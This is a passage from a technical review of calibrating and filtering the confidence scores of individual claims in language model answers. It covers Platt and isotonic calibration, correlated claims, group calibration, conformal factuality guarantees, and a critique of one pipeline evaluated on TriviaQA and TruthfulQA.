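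| 0.4 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The probabilities of 0 and 1 at the ends are due to overfitting. Claims scored 0.2 get a probability of 0 because of a single wrong claim, and claims scored 0.8 or more get a probability of 1 because of two correct ones. If the true rate at the top were 0.7, two such claims would both be correct about half the time. A larger sample narrows the range of scores affected but doesn't remove the problem, because isotonic regression gives the highest-scoring claim in the fitting data a probability of exactly 1 whenever that claim is correct and no other claim shares its score. A user who acts on the probabilities may therefore want to cap them, say at 0.99.

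When a new score falls between fitted ones, a program can assign it to the nearest block or interpolate. Scores outside the fitted range usually get the value at the nearest end, as in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026). In this example, a new claim with a score of 0.97 would get a probability of 1.

Isotonic regression and binning set each block's probability to the average of its labels, so their calibration error on the fitting data is zero. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that isotonic regression's calibration error on new claims also shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but the guaranteed rate is slow, roughly $n^{-1/6}$. At that rate, halving the error takes 64 times as many claims. This is an upper bound, and the error may fall faster in practice.

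### What happens to the ranking

Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores keeps the claims in the same order, so AUROC and AURC don't change. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing. Platt scaling is strictly increasing if its slope is positive, as it was in all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. A negative slope means that claims with higher scores tended to be correct less often in the fitting data, which is a reason to look for a better score or a mistake in the labels before using the calibrator.

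Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two claims, but it creates ties. In the example, AUROC is 0.75 for the raw scores and 0.84 after isotonic regression. The increase comes from pairs in which the incorrect claim had the higher score, which count as half right instead of wrong once they are tied. Isotonic regression can never lower AUROC on the fitting data, because it merges claims only where the labels are out of order. On new claims AUROC can fall, and the ties may hide real differences. Histogram binning also creates ties, and it can reverse the order of claims because a higher bin can have a lower accuracy than the one below it.

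When several claims have the same calibrated probability and readers can check only some of them, the simple solution is to display that probability and order the claims by raw score.

Verbal scores have many ties because claims with the same confidence phrase get the same score. With six phrases, as in the long-answer tests by Bouchard and colleagues, any calibrator is a table of six numbers. Isotonic regression first merges all claims with the same phrase into one point, with their average label as its value and their number as its weight. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) describes this procedure for ties in general. Suppose 85 of 100 claims with a stated confidence of 80% are correct, and 480 of 600 claims at 100% are correct. Accuracy falls from 0.85 to 0.80 as stated confidence rises, so isotonic regression gives both levels $565/700\approx0.81$.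 Overfitting is a smaller danger with verbal scores because each level usually contains many claims, but in this example the calibrator removes the model's distinction between the two levels.

### Comparisons on language model scores

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares all four methods on verbalised confidence. It fits each calibrator on half of the scores and tests it on the other half. The models are small, and the questions come from PopQA and NQ-Open, which ask for short facts, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions. The figures are ECE values.

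| Model and questions | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

Temperature scaling failed on the three sets of short-answer questions because it cannot move scores from above 0.5 to below it. For a very overconfident model, it can at best squeeze all scores towards 0.5. If Llama answered about 20% of the PopQA questions correctly, scores near 0.5 would leave an error of 0.30, almost exactly the value in the table. Temperature scaling worked on MMLU, probably because accuracy was above 50%. Platt scaling did well on every dataset, though it could reach the same ECE by giving nearly every answer the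 base rate.

Histogram binning increased the error on MMLU, which is harder to explain, because binning should at least recover the average accuracy. Verbalised scores have many ties, so the way the program assigned tied scores to bins may have caused this.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) provides more support for isotonic regression. It applied the method to the verbalised confidence of three models on seven data sets, with a model's ability to answer a question as the target rather than the correctness of one answer. ECE fell in 19 of the 21 cases, and its average dropped from 0.209 to 0.042. In the other two, the raw error was already below 0.015, so the calibrator had little to correct and added noise. On one data set, two of the models still had errors of 0.16 and 0.17 after calibration.

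Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested scores based on token probabilities on three sets of mathematics problems. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling both reduced calibration error considerably on problems from the same set. Isotonic regression often needed only 50 labelled examples, fewer than one might expect for such a flexible method, though the number varied with the difficulty of the problems. Each example was the answer to a separate problem, and 50 claims taken from two long answers would be much less informative.

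*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of calibrators, ran nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images, and none on language. Of these, 1,159 had two classes, as claims do. Smooth calibration functions beat methods based on bins, which fits the good results for Platt scaling above. But language model scores often have more ties and bunch more near 1 than those of ordinary classifiers, so the ranking may not fully carry over.

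These results favour Platt scaling as the default for claim scores, with isotonic regression as the main alternative. None of the three language model studies scored separate claims from long answers, where the labelled examples are no longer independent.

### Claims from the same answer are not independent

Claims from the same answer share a question, a topic and often a source of error. For example, if a model writing a biography confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography's 25 claims may be wrong for that reason, and labelling all 25 provides little more information than labelling five.

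Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If each answer has $m$ claims and the errors of two claims from the same answer have an average correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would carry the same information. (The formula for correlated judges in the section on labels has the same form.) With 25 claims per answer and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is $1+24\times0.2=5.8$, so 12,500 claims from 500 answers are as informative as about 2,160 independent claims. If measured accuracy is 0.80, its standard error is 0.0086, compared with 0.0036 if all the claims were treated as independent.

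The correlation of $\rho = 0.2$ is an assumption. At 0.05 the same data would be equivalent to about 5,700 independent claims, and at 0.5 to about 960. An analyst can estimate $\rho$ from the labelled data by checking how often claims from the same answer err in the same direction after allowing for their scores.

On a fixed budget, it is better to label a few claims from each of many answers. If claims from the same answer have a correlation of 0.2, 2,500 claims taken five at a time from 500 answers give as much information as about 1,390 independent claims. Taking them 25 at a time from 100 answers reduces that to about 430. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, both sets cost $18,750.

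The dependence also affects how to divide the data. If claims from one answer appear in both the fitting and the test data, the test results can be inflated. For example, the calibrator may learn from some of the confused biography's claims that those scored 0.9 are often wrong, which would improve its results on the rest of that biography. The analyst should therefore keep all claims from a question in the same set, along with those from other questions about the same person or event. Liu and Wu split their biographies by person, used 80% for fitting and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Conformal thresholds, which set a cut-off for the claims to keep, require the same separation.

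Error bars also have to account for claims being grouped by question. For a bootstrap interval, a program draws 500 questions at random from the 500 in the data, with repeats allowed, takes every claim from each drawn question, and recalculates ECE. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a rough interval. Drawing individual claims instead would make the interval too narrow, by a factor of about 2.4 if the design effect is 5.8. To include uncertainty in the calibrator, the program also has to refit it each time on resampled fitting questions.

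A calibrator can also use the scores of other claims in the same answer. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026), which scores the separate parts of compound answers, includes a calibrator that uses each part's rank among its neighbours and the highest score in the group. Applied to claims, such a calibrator could assign a score of 0.7 a different probability in an answer full of 0.9s than in one where 0.7 is the highest score. Unlike ordinary Platt scaling, it can change the ranking of claims across answers.

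### Calibration within groups

A calibrator can be right on average but wrong for every kind of question. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.8 to a set of claims, half about famous people and half about obscure people, and that 95% of the claims about famous people and 65% of those about obscure people are correct. Overall accuracy is 80%, which matches the assigned probability, but that probability is 15 points too low for claims about famous people and 15 points too high for claims about obscure ones.

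Multicalibration asks for calibration within each group as well as overall:

$$P(z=1\mid p=\beta,\ \text{claim in group } g)=\beta\quad\text{for every } \beta \text{ and every } g$$

The groups may overlap. One claim can belong to "women", "athletes" and "little-known people" at the same time, so fitting a separate calibrator to each group isn't enough.

One solution extends Platt scaling with a separate shift for each group:

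$$p=\sigma\Bigl(\lambda_0+\lambda_1 s+\sum_{g}\lambda_g\,\mathbf{1}[\text{claim in } g]\Bigr)$$

The other method extends histogram binning. It finds the combination of confidence level and group with the largest squared error, weighted by the number of claims in it, and corrects those claims' scores by their average error. It repeats this until the corrections stop helping.

Liu and Wu tested both methods on 206,620 claims from biographies that Llama 2 7B wrote about 8,541 people, with about 24 claims per biography. Each claim's raw score was the share of four other biographies that supported it. They formed 77 groups based on nationality, sex or gender, professional sport, an entry in the film database IMDb, and the number of facts Wikidata holds about the person. The table shows the square root of each method's average squared error, which is roughly the typical gap between confidence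 and accuracy.

| Calibrator | All claims | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Histogram binning | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Platt scaling | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Histogram binning with groups | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Platt scaling with groups | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Ordinary Platt scaling looked nearly perfect overall, but its probabilities were typically off by 24 percentage points in the group of people from Europe and the Middle East with few facts in Wikidata. The five groups that gained most from group calibration all consisted of people with few Wikidata facts. The pattern was the same with Mistral 7B.

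Group calibration also improved the Brier score for Llama from 0.152 to 0.143. Hardly any of this gain can have come from better overall calibration, because the squared calibration error after ordinary Platt scaling was only 0.0002. The group shifts must have separated true claims from false ones better. They can do this by changing the ranking, since a claim about a famous person can now rank above one about an obscure person with the same raw score.

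The labels came from an automatic comparison with Wikipedia, mostly by the same older Llama model, so part of what the calibrator learned about little-known people may be that Wikipedia omits true claims about them. The method also needs a lot of data. When Liu and Wu repeated the test with 683 people, group shifts reduced the error in the worst group only from 0.22 to 0.19 for Llama, and slightly worsened overall calibration for Mistral.

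Often the groups aren't known in advance. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) formed groups in two ways, though they scored whole answers to short questions rather than individual claims. They clustered questions with similar meanings, or asked a language model yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it requires at least high-school knowledge. The basic version of repeated binning overfitted badly. On TruthfulQA its Brier score was 0.305, compared with 0.204 for simple binning without groups. The researchers reduced it to 0.202, barely better than simple binning, by correcting larger sets of answers at a time, adjusting scores with a Platt-like function instead of a constant, and stopping as soon as the error on separate data no longer fell.

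In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate Platt calibrator to each cluster of similar code-revision examples. Across 14 models, this worked better than one shared calibrator. The improvement was clear for changes requested by reviewers and less clear for bug and security repairs. Separate fits require more labels than group shifts because each cluster needs its own slope.

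### When new questions differ from the fitting data

A calibrator learned from one set of questions tends to work on new questions of the same kind. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that confidence calibrated on validation data stayed calibrated on test data from the same source. Calibrators are less reliable on different kinds of questions.

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) shows how much the required correction can vary between datasets, although it didn't test calibrators. GPT-4o answered 90% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.07. On SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions, it got 35% right, with an ECE of 0.45. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence on SimpleQA was still around 0.8, a drop of perhaps 10 points from TriviaQA, while accuracy dropped by 55. A calibrator fitted on TriviaQA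 would barely change the scores, so most of the error on SimpleQA would remain. One fitted on SimpleQA would assign probabilities that are too low to correct TriviaQA answers.

Ma and colleagues tested calibrators on other data sets and models, and found that a calibrator often transfers from one set to another but fails in the opposite direction. One plausible reason is the range of scores in the data used to fit it. A calibrator fitted on easy problems has little data on low scores and has to extrapolate, while one fitted on a mixture has examples across the whole scale. A successful test in one direction therefore does not prove that two sets of questions are interchangeable.

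Sometimes a simple correction is enough. If only the share of correct claims changes, from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ to $\pi_{\text{new}}$, while the scores of true claims and of false claims keep their distributions, then Bayes' rule requires only a shift in log-odds:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{new}})=\mathrm{logit}(p)+\mathrm{logit}(\pi_{\text{new}})-\mathrm{logit}(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

If the share of true claims drops from 0.90 to 0.35, adjusting for the new share lowers a claim's probability from 0.95 to 0.53. This adjustment needs only enough new labels to estimate the new share, far fewer than a full refit. But it assumes that scores are distributed as before within true claims and within false claims. That assumption is doubtful when harder topics also make false claims sound more certain, and a larger share of false-premise questions could violate it too.

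Group calibration helps if the mix of known groups changes, because each group already has its own correction. It offers little protection against kinds of questions absent from the fitting data. Detommaso and colleagues note that their guarantees hold only for prompts like those in the calibration set, not for prompts designed to cause errors. The practical safeguard is to regularly label a fresh sample of claims from real use and compare their accuracy with the stated probabilities.

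### Choosing a calibrator

The first step is to calculate the effective sample size, which is the number of labelled claims divided by the design effect. No study gives exact limits, so the cut-offs below are rules of thumb based on the results above.

| Effective sample size | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Under 50 | Platt scaling with a penalty towards the raw scores |
| 50 to 1,000 | Platt scaling, with isotonic regression as a comparison |
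| Over 1,000 | Whichever of the two has the lower Brier score on separate questions |
| Tens of thousands, with known groups | Platt scaling with a shift for each group |

In the last row, the number of claims in each group matters more than the total number. With the assumed correlation of 0.2, Liu and Wu's large fitting set was equivalent to about 29,000 independent claims and their small one to about 2,400. Only the large set brought a big improvement in the worst group. A few thousand independent claims may be enough when there are only a handful of large groups.

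The best calibration method also depends on the type of score. Scores based on token probabilities vary continuously and suit Platt scaling on the logit. Isotonic regression is worth trying if the reliability diagram has a bend that Platt's curve can't follow, for example where accuracy is flat up to a score of 0.9 and then rises steeply. For verbal scores with five or six levels, the accuracy at each level can serve as the probability, with isotonic pooling where two levels are out of order. Levels with fewer than about 50 effective claims should be merged with a neighbour. Counts over ten sampled answers have eleven levels, and isotonic regression works well for them if each level has enough claims. If not, Platt scaling can use the count itself, because the logit is infinite at counts of zero and ten.

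Temperature scaling makes sense only if claims scored 0.5 are right about half the time. It is useless for measures such as PageRank, whose scores lie near zero even though most of the claims are correct.

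## Deciding which claims to keep, check or drop

With a calibrated probability, a reader can compare the expected cost of trusting a claim with the cost of checking it. If a claim has probability $p$ of being correct, an error costs $L$ and a check costs $k$, then checking pays when

$$(1-p)\,L>k,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<1-\frac{k}{L}.$$

Suppose a freight planner has an answer about shipping on the Danube, with four claims at confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40. Acting on a false claim costs $50 on average, and looking one up costs $4. The threshold for checking is $1-4/50=0.92$, so the planner checks every claim except the first. The three checks cost $12 and the unchecked claim adds an expected loss of $2.50, for an expected total of $14.50, compared with $16 for checking all four claims and $45 for checking none.

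If a check catches only 80% of errors, its benefit shrinks to $0.8\,(1-p)L$ and the threshold falls to 0.90. The cost of an error can also differ between claims. A wrong water depth might cost $500, so the claim is worth checking even at 0.95. A wrong opening year for a canal might cost $5, which is too little to justify a check even at 0.40.

Dropping a claim is the best choice when the claim is doubtful and not worth the price of a check. Let $v$ be the value of a true claim to the reader. Keeping it unchecked is worth $pv-(1-p)L$ on average, checking it is worth $pv-k$, and dropping it is worth nothing. With $v=\$5$:

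| Probability | Keep unchecked | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $2.25 | $0.75 | Keep |
| 0.90 | −$0.50 | $0.50 | Check |
| 0.85 | −$3.25 | $0.25 | Check |
| 0.40 | −$28.00 | −$2.00 | Drop |

A program that can't check anything has only two options, and it should keep a claim when $p>L/(L+v)$, here about 0.91.

These rules use the probability's value, so they need calibration as well as a good ranking. If claims assigned a probability of 0.95 were correct only 80% of the time, the planner would still skip the check, and the expected loss per claim would be $10 instead of $2.50.

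### One score for the whole answer

Sometimes the user must decide about the whole answer, such as whether to publish it or send it to a reviewer. This requires combining the four claim probabilities into one number, and the right way to do so depends on what the user wants to know.

| Combination | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.775 | Expected share of correct claims |
| Minimum | 0.40 | Probability that the most doubtful claim is correct |
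| Product | 0.29 | Probability that every claim is correct, if errors are independent |
| Geometric mean | 0.73 | The product, adjusted for the number of claims |

The mean requires no assumption about how errors are related, because expected values add (3.1 correct claims out of 4). The probability that two claims are both correct is the probability of the first times the probability of the second *given that the first is correct*, so the product of the plain probabilities is valid only if the first claim being correct doesn't change the probability that the second is.

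Claims in one answer tend to be right or wrong together, so the probability that all are correct is usually higher than the product of their individual probabilities. Without an assumption about dependence, the probability that all four claims in this example are correct could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.40. The lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the four error probabilities, and the upper limit is the probability of the claim least likely to be correct.

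The product also falls as answers get longer. Twenty-five claims at 0.95 each have a product of 0.28, slightly below that of the four-claim answer with one very doubtful claim.

Bouchard and colleagues measured how well several of these combinations correlate with the share of correct claims in each answer. On biographies, the correlation for the mean of the sampled-support scores was 0.56 to 0.73, depending on the model. Across the scoring methods, taking the minimum instead of the mean lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The geometric mean, and an average that weights claims by rank, beat the plain mean in about a fifth of cases.

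This comparison favours the mean, which directly estimates the share of correct claims. It doesn't show that the minimum is bad at finding answers with at least one error, and the researchers suggest that the minimum may suit high-risk uses where any unsupported claim matters.

### What filtering gains and loses

A program can also delete the claims with the lowest scores and have a language model rewrite the rest as continuous text. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. Scoring claims by sampled support generally improved accuracy the most, and claim graphs improved it almost as much.

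The filter improved accuracy but reduced coverage. Out of every 100 original claims, 72 were true. The filter kept 50, of which about 45 were true. It therefore removed about 23 of the 28 false claims and about 27 of the 72 true ones, so more than half of the claims it removed were true.

About one in ten of the remaining claims is still false, and the reader no longer sees any sign of doubt. Bouchard and colleagues warn that the rewritten text sounds more confident and may encourage too much trust, so their software also returns the original answer, the score of every claim and a list of the claims it removed. CURE, the training method from *Think Through Uncertainty*, also drops claims below a threshold, but prints the confidence next to each claim it keeps. When a person will read the answer, marking doubtful claims seems better than deleting them, because the reader can still check them.

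### Conformal factuality, step by step

Removing half of the claims is an arbitrary choice. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the threshold so that a filtered answer contains no false claim with a probability that the user chooses. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives thresholds from labelled examples without assuming a particular distribution for the scores. The procedure has four steps:

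1. Collect answers to $n$ questions, and give every claim in them a score and a label. (Papers on the method call this a calibration set, although the procedure doesn't fit any probabilities.)
2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which every kept claim is correct. If the filter keeps claims that score above the threshold, this is the score of the highest-scoring false claim. An answer with no false claims gets a threshold low enough to keep everything.
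3. Sort the $n$ thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the user accepts and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Apply this threshold to every new answer.

For step 2, suppose an answer has claims scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40, and only the third is false. The answer's threshold is 0.85, so the filter removes the false claim and also the true claim at 0.40.

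With 19 labelled answers and an error target of 10%, the position in step 3 is $20\times0.9=18$. If the three highest thresholds are 0.81, 0.88 and 0.97, the 18th smallest is 0.88. For a new answer with the same four scores, the method then keeps the claims scored 0.95 and 0.90.

The guarantee is

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{every kept claim is correct})\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit also requires that no two answers have the same threshold. The condition for the guarantee is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled answers and the new one is equally probable. Independent questions from the same source, put through the same model, extractor and scorer, meet this condition.

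If the 20 answers are exchangeable, the new answer's lowest safe threshold is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The chosen threshold is high enough whenever that rank is 18 or lower, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the method uses only their order. Errors within an answer can also depend on each other in any way, since the method treats each answer as one example.

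A 10% target needs at least nine labelled answers, and a 5% target needs at least 19. With fewer, meeting the target requires dropping every claim. Thresholds set with these minimum numbers are unstable, because the guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled answers. With 19 answers and a 10% target, about one set in 20 would give a threshold whose true success rate is below 77%.

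*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested 90% and 95% targets on only 60 questions that each require facts from several documents. Even if labelled answers to 59 of them were used to set the 95% threshold, it would be the third-highest score, so a few unusual answers could change it a lot.

Here too, which claims count as correct depends on how they were labelled. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective statements as correct, while in the multi-hop test only claims supported by the evidence counted.

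Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 answers by hand for each of three data sets and scored claims by how often they appeared in five other answers. Across 1,000 random splits into halves, the average share of fully correct answers closely matched the target. The share varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 0.09, partly because each test half had only 25 answers.

The filter raised the share of biographies without a false claim from 25–30% to about 80%, but it removed about half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share of answers without a false claim rose by about 15 percentage points when the filter removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, the share rose by a similar amount when the filter removed only about 10% of the claims.

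### Many claims removed

Conformal filtering removes so much because one false claim makes the whole answer count as a failure. A few high-scoring false claims in the labelled answers can raise the threshold for every new answer.

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) includes an example in which GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee required deleting almost all of its answer, but lowering the guarantee to 63% allowed almost all of it to stay.

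They propose two remedies. The first is to score claims with a weighted combination of four existing scores, with the weights chosen to keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions, with the guarantee fixed at 90%, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. The second is to lower the guarantee for difficult questions until about 70% of the claims can stay, and to tell the user the new level. The stated levels ranged from 50% to 85% and agreed well with the measured rates, although those rates depend on labels that GPT-3.5-Turbo produced by comparing its own claims with reference answers.

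Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* that a variable error rate is unsuitable for medicine or law, where users need a fixed guarantee. The objection is fair if a program acts on the answer automatically, but a person who sees "63%" can at least decide to look for a better source.

Their own method keeps the error rate fixed and changes the filter. It sorts the claims by score, highest first, and keeps them until the product of their scores would fall below a threshold. For scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40, the running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.73 and 0.29, so a threshold of 0.70 keeps three claims. If every claim scores 0.95, the same threshold keeps at most six, because each additional claim adds to the risk of an error.

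The ideal version of this rule assumes that errors are independent, but the guarantee holds without that assumption because the threshold is set using labelled answers. Noh and colleagues also combine scores from several language models, and they report that their method keeps substantially more claims than earlier conformal filters.

A filter can also meet its target by deleting everything, since an empty answer contains no false claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that this often happens at high targets. If 90 of 100 filtered answers count as correct and 40 are empty, only 50 of the 60 non-empty answers (83%) are correct. The researchers recommend reporting the share of non-empty answers and their accuracy separately, and testing whether the remaining content is enough to answer the question.

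### A guarantee only on average

Like a calibrator, a conformal threshold can be right on average but wrong for particular kinds of question. Cherian and colleagues found this pattern in biographies of 8,516 people. When they used one threshold for everyone, the error rate after filtering varied with how many views the person's Wikipedia page had, and answers about little-known people were less reliable.

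A method can guarantee the same success rate for each group of questions, but guaranteeing it for every possible question would make the output useless. If the groups don't overlap, an analyst can run the procedure separately in each one, as Noh and colleagues do, but each group then needs its own labelled answers. Cherian and colleagues use a form of regression that also handles overlapping groups. In their test on biographies, it made the success rate nearly equal across levels of popularity by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. They had to allow up to three false claims per biography because the scores separated true claims from false ones too poorly for a stricter target.

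In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) adjust the threshold to each question. When they used a single threshold for text Mistral 7B wrote about inventions and landmarks, the filter met its target overall but was too strict for inventions and too lenient for landmarks.

In this method, a small neural network takes a numerical representation of the question and predicts how much uncertainty the filter can safely accept. The method divides each claim's uncertainty by this prediction, then sets a single conformal threshold on separate data. This preserved the average guarantee and brought both categories close to the target. But the improvement for each category isn't guaranteed, and the method needs labelled answers to train the network and set the threshold.

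### Claims that depend on each other

Filtering can leave an answer in which every claim is true but the reasoning no longer makes sense. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a mathematics problem, where the ordinary filter removed a step that calculated a slope but kept the next step, "Setting these equal". The guarantee still holds in such cases because it covers only whether each kept claim is correct on its own.

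Rubin-Toles and colleagues require each kept claim to follow from the question, known facts and the claims kept before it. GPT-4o draws a graph showing which claims depend on which others. The method then considers only sets that include every claim their members depend on, and chooses among them with the conformal procedure. On competition mathematics problems, it reached 90% factuality under this stricter definition while keeping at least 80% of the claims.

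Accounting for dependencies between claims matters more when filtering mathematical proofs than biographies, but explanations also contain dependent claims. For example, "This lets barges travel on to the North Sea" is hard to follow if the filter has removed the preceding sentence about a canal.

### When new answers differ from the labelled ones

Chen and colleagues broke the exchangeability condition to see how much it matters. They gave language models a reference text with each question, which should have made it easier to answer correctly than from memory.

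One test set the threshold with 50 GPT-4 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, then applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the drop was largest on mathematics problems. Some scores that compare claims with the reference text were better at meeting the target, but only by removing many more true claims, and they didn't meet it consistently with other models.

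In another test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of fully correct answers dropped sharply as the number of false claims rose. The researchers also replaced correct claims in the labelled answers used to set the threshold. With 25% replaced in the test answers, replacing 10% in the labelled answers still left the results far below the target. Replacing 25% or more brought the results back up to the target, but the stricter threshold left many more answers empty.

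The theorem doesn't cover such changes, so these failures don't contradict it. The guarantee no longer applies once the developer changes the model or the extractor, or once users start asking different kinds of questions, for example more with false premises. The developer then has to reset the threshold using newly labelled answers. A similar method can limit how often a system answers false-premise questions directly, but it needs a score for the question's premises as well as for the claims in the answer.

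## Testing the full procedure on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA

Most of the evidence so far concerns one step at a time. Abbasli and colleagues tested the full procedure, from splitting the answer to calibrating the scores, and compared it with simpler methods. In their August 2026 workshop paper, they report that the procedure lowers calibration error on trivia questions but fails on questions that invite false answers. However, their published figures for trivia show less calibration error than uncorrected whole-answer scores for only two of the four models where the comparison is possible. The figures also conflict with their explanation for the failure.

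### The pipeline

The procedure has five stages:

1. The model answers the question, taking the most probable token at each step. It can also answer N more times with random sampling.
2. GPT-4o-mini splits the main answer into claims.
3. A verifier checks each claim. It can be a language model, with or without retrieved documents, or a web search.
4. A program turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.
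5. Temperature or Platt scaling corrects the number. If the user needs one score for the whole answer, the program takes the mean or the minimum over the claims.

The raw score is the weighted average described earlier, with $\alpha$ as the weight of the consistency score. For Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the verification score is the geometric mean of the claim's token probabilities. For GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, it is a verbal confidence rating converted to a number. The paper describes a 14-level scale but prints only seven levels, from "very low" (0) to "very high" (1). "High" converts to 0.70, so if a model rates every true claim "high", its confidence in those claims looks 30 percentage points too low before calibration.

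Abbasli and colleagues used held-out questions to choose $\alpha$ separately for each model and data set, and set it to 0 where they had no such questions. On TriviaQA, $\alpha$ was 1.0 for GPT-4o, 0.8 for Llama, 0.7 for Qwen, 0.3 for Mistral and 0 for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o's score, which gave the best result of all, therefore used only agreement between samples and not the verification stage.

The paper estimates that the procedure takes about six language model calls per question: one for the answer, one to extract the claims and one to verify each of about four claims. This estimate omits the extra samples, which every setting with $\alpha$ above 0 needs. Ten samples would add ten calls to generate them and ten to split them into claims, for a total of 26. At $\alpha=1$ the program could skip the four verification calls, reducing the total to 22.

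### The two sets of questions

TriviaQA pairs 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts with answers and supporting texts, making more than 650,000 combinations. Abbasli and colleagues used 12,000 questions for training and 1,500 for testing. They took this split from *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (2024), which trained a small model to predict how often a larger one answers correctly.

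Trivia is an odd test for a method meant for long answers. The correct reply is usually a name or a date, yet the extractor produced three to five claims per answer. The benefit Abbasli and colleagues expect is largest when an answer mixes several true and false facts, but neither data set asks for such answers. The reference answers show only whether the reply is right, and the paper doesn't explain how the other claims were labeled.

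TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the questions to draw out falsehoods that language models pick up from human writing. They tested their first drafts on GPT-3 and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 questions. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. Each question comes with true and false reference answers and a source.

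In TruthfulQA, an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. The best model of the time was truthful on 58% of the questions, and a person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of 250. Lin, Hilton and Evans intended the benchmark for models that have seen no examples from it, because examples would probably make a model look more truthful than it is. Abbasli and colleagues, however, trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half, about 408. They also put ten examples in the prompt for some baselines.

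### How many of the 817 questions have a false premise

Many TruthfulQA questions invite a misconception without having a false premise, although Abbasli and colleagues describe the dataset as a test of false-premise questions. "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" presupposes nothing false, and "no" is a direct and correct answer. By contrast, "What rules do all artificial intelligences currently follow?" falsely presupposes that such rules exist.

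Nobody seems to have published a count of the TruthfulQA questions that contain false presuppositions. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024), a survey of question-answering data sets, puts TruthfulQA in a category for questions with false presuppositions or misconceptions and doesn't separate the two. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tests models on four benchmarks for false presuppositions, but not on TruthfulQA.

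The TruthfulQA paper shows nine example questions in its main text. By the definition used here, the question about artificial intelligences clearly has a false presupposition. Two others are debatable. One asks what cold weather tells us about global warming, which assumes that it tells us something, and the other asks for a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire. The remaining six, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, have no false presupposition. The nine aren't a random sample, so we can't estimate from them what percentage of all 817 questions have one. But they show that an average over TruthfulQA combines questions with and without false premises, and Abbasli and colleagues don't report a separate result for the false-premise questions.

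### The methods compared

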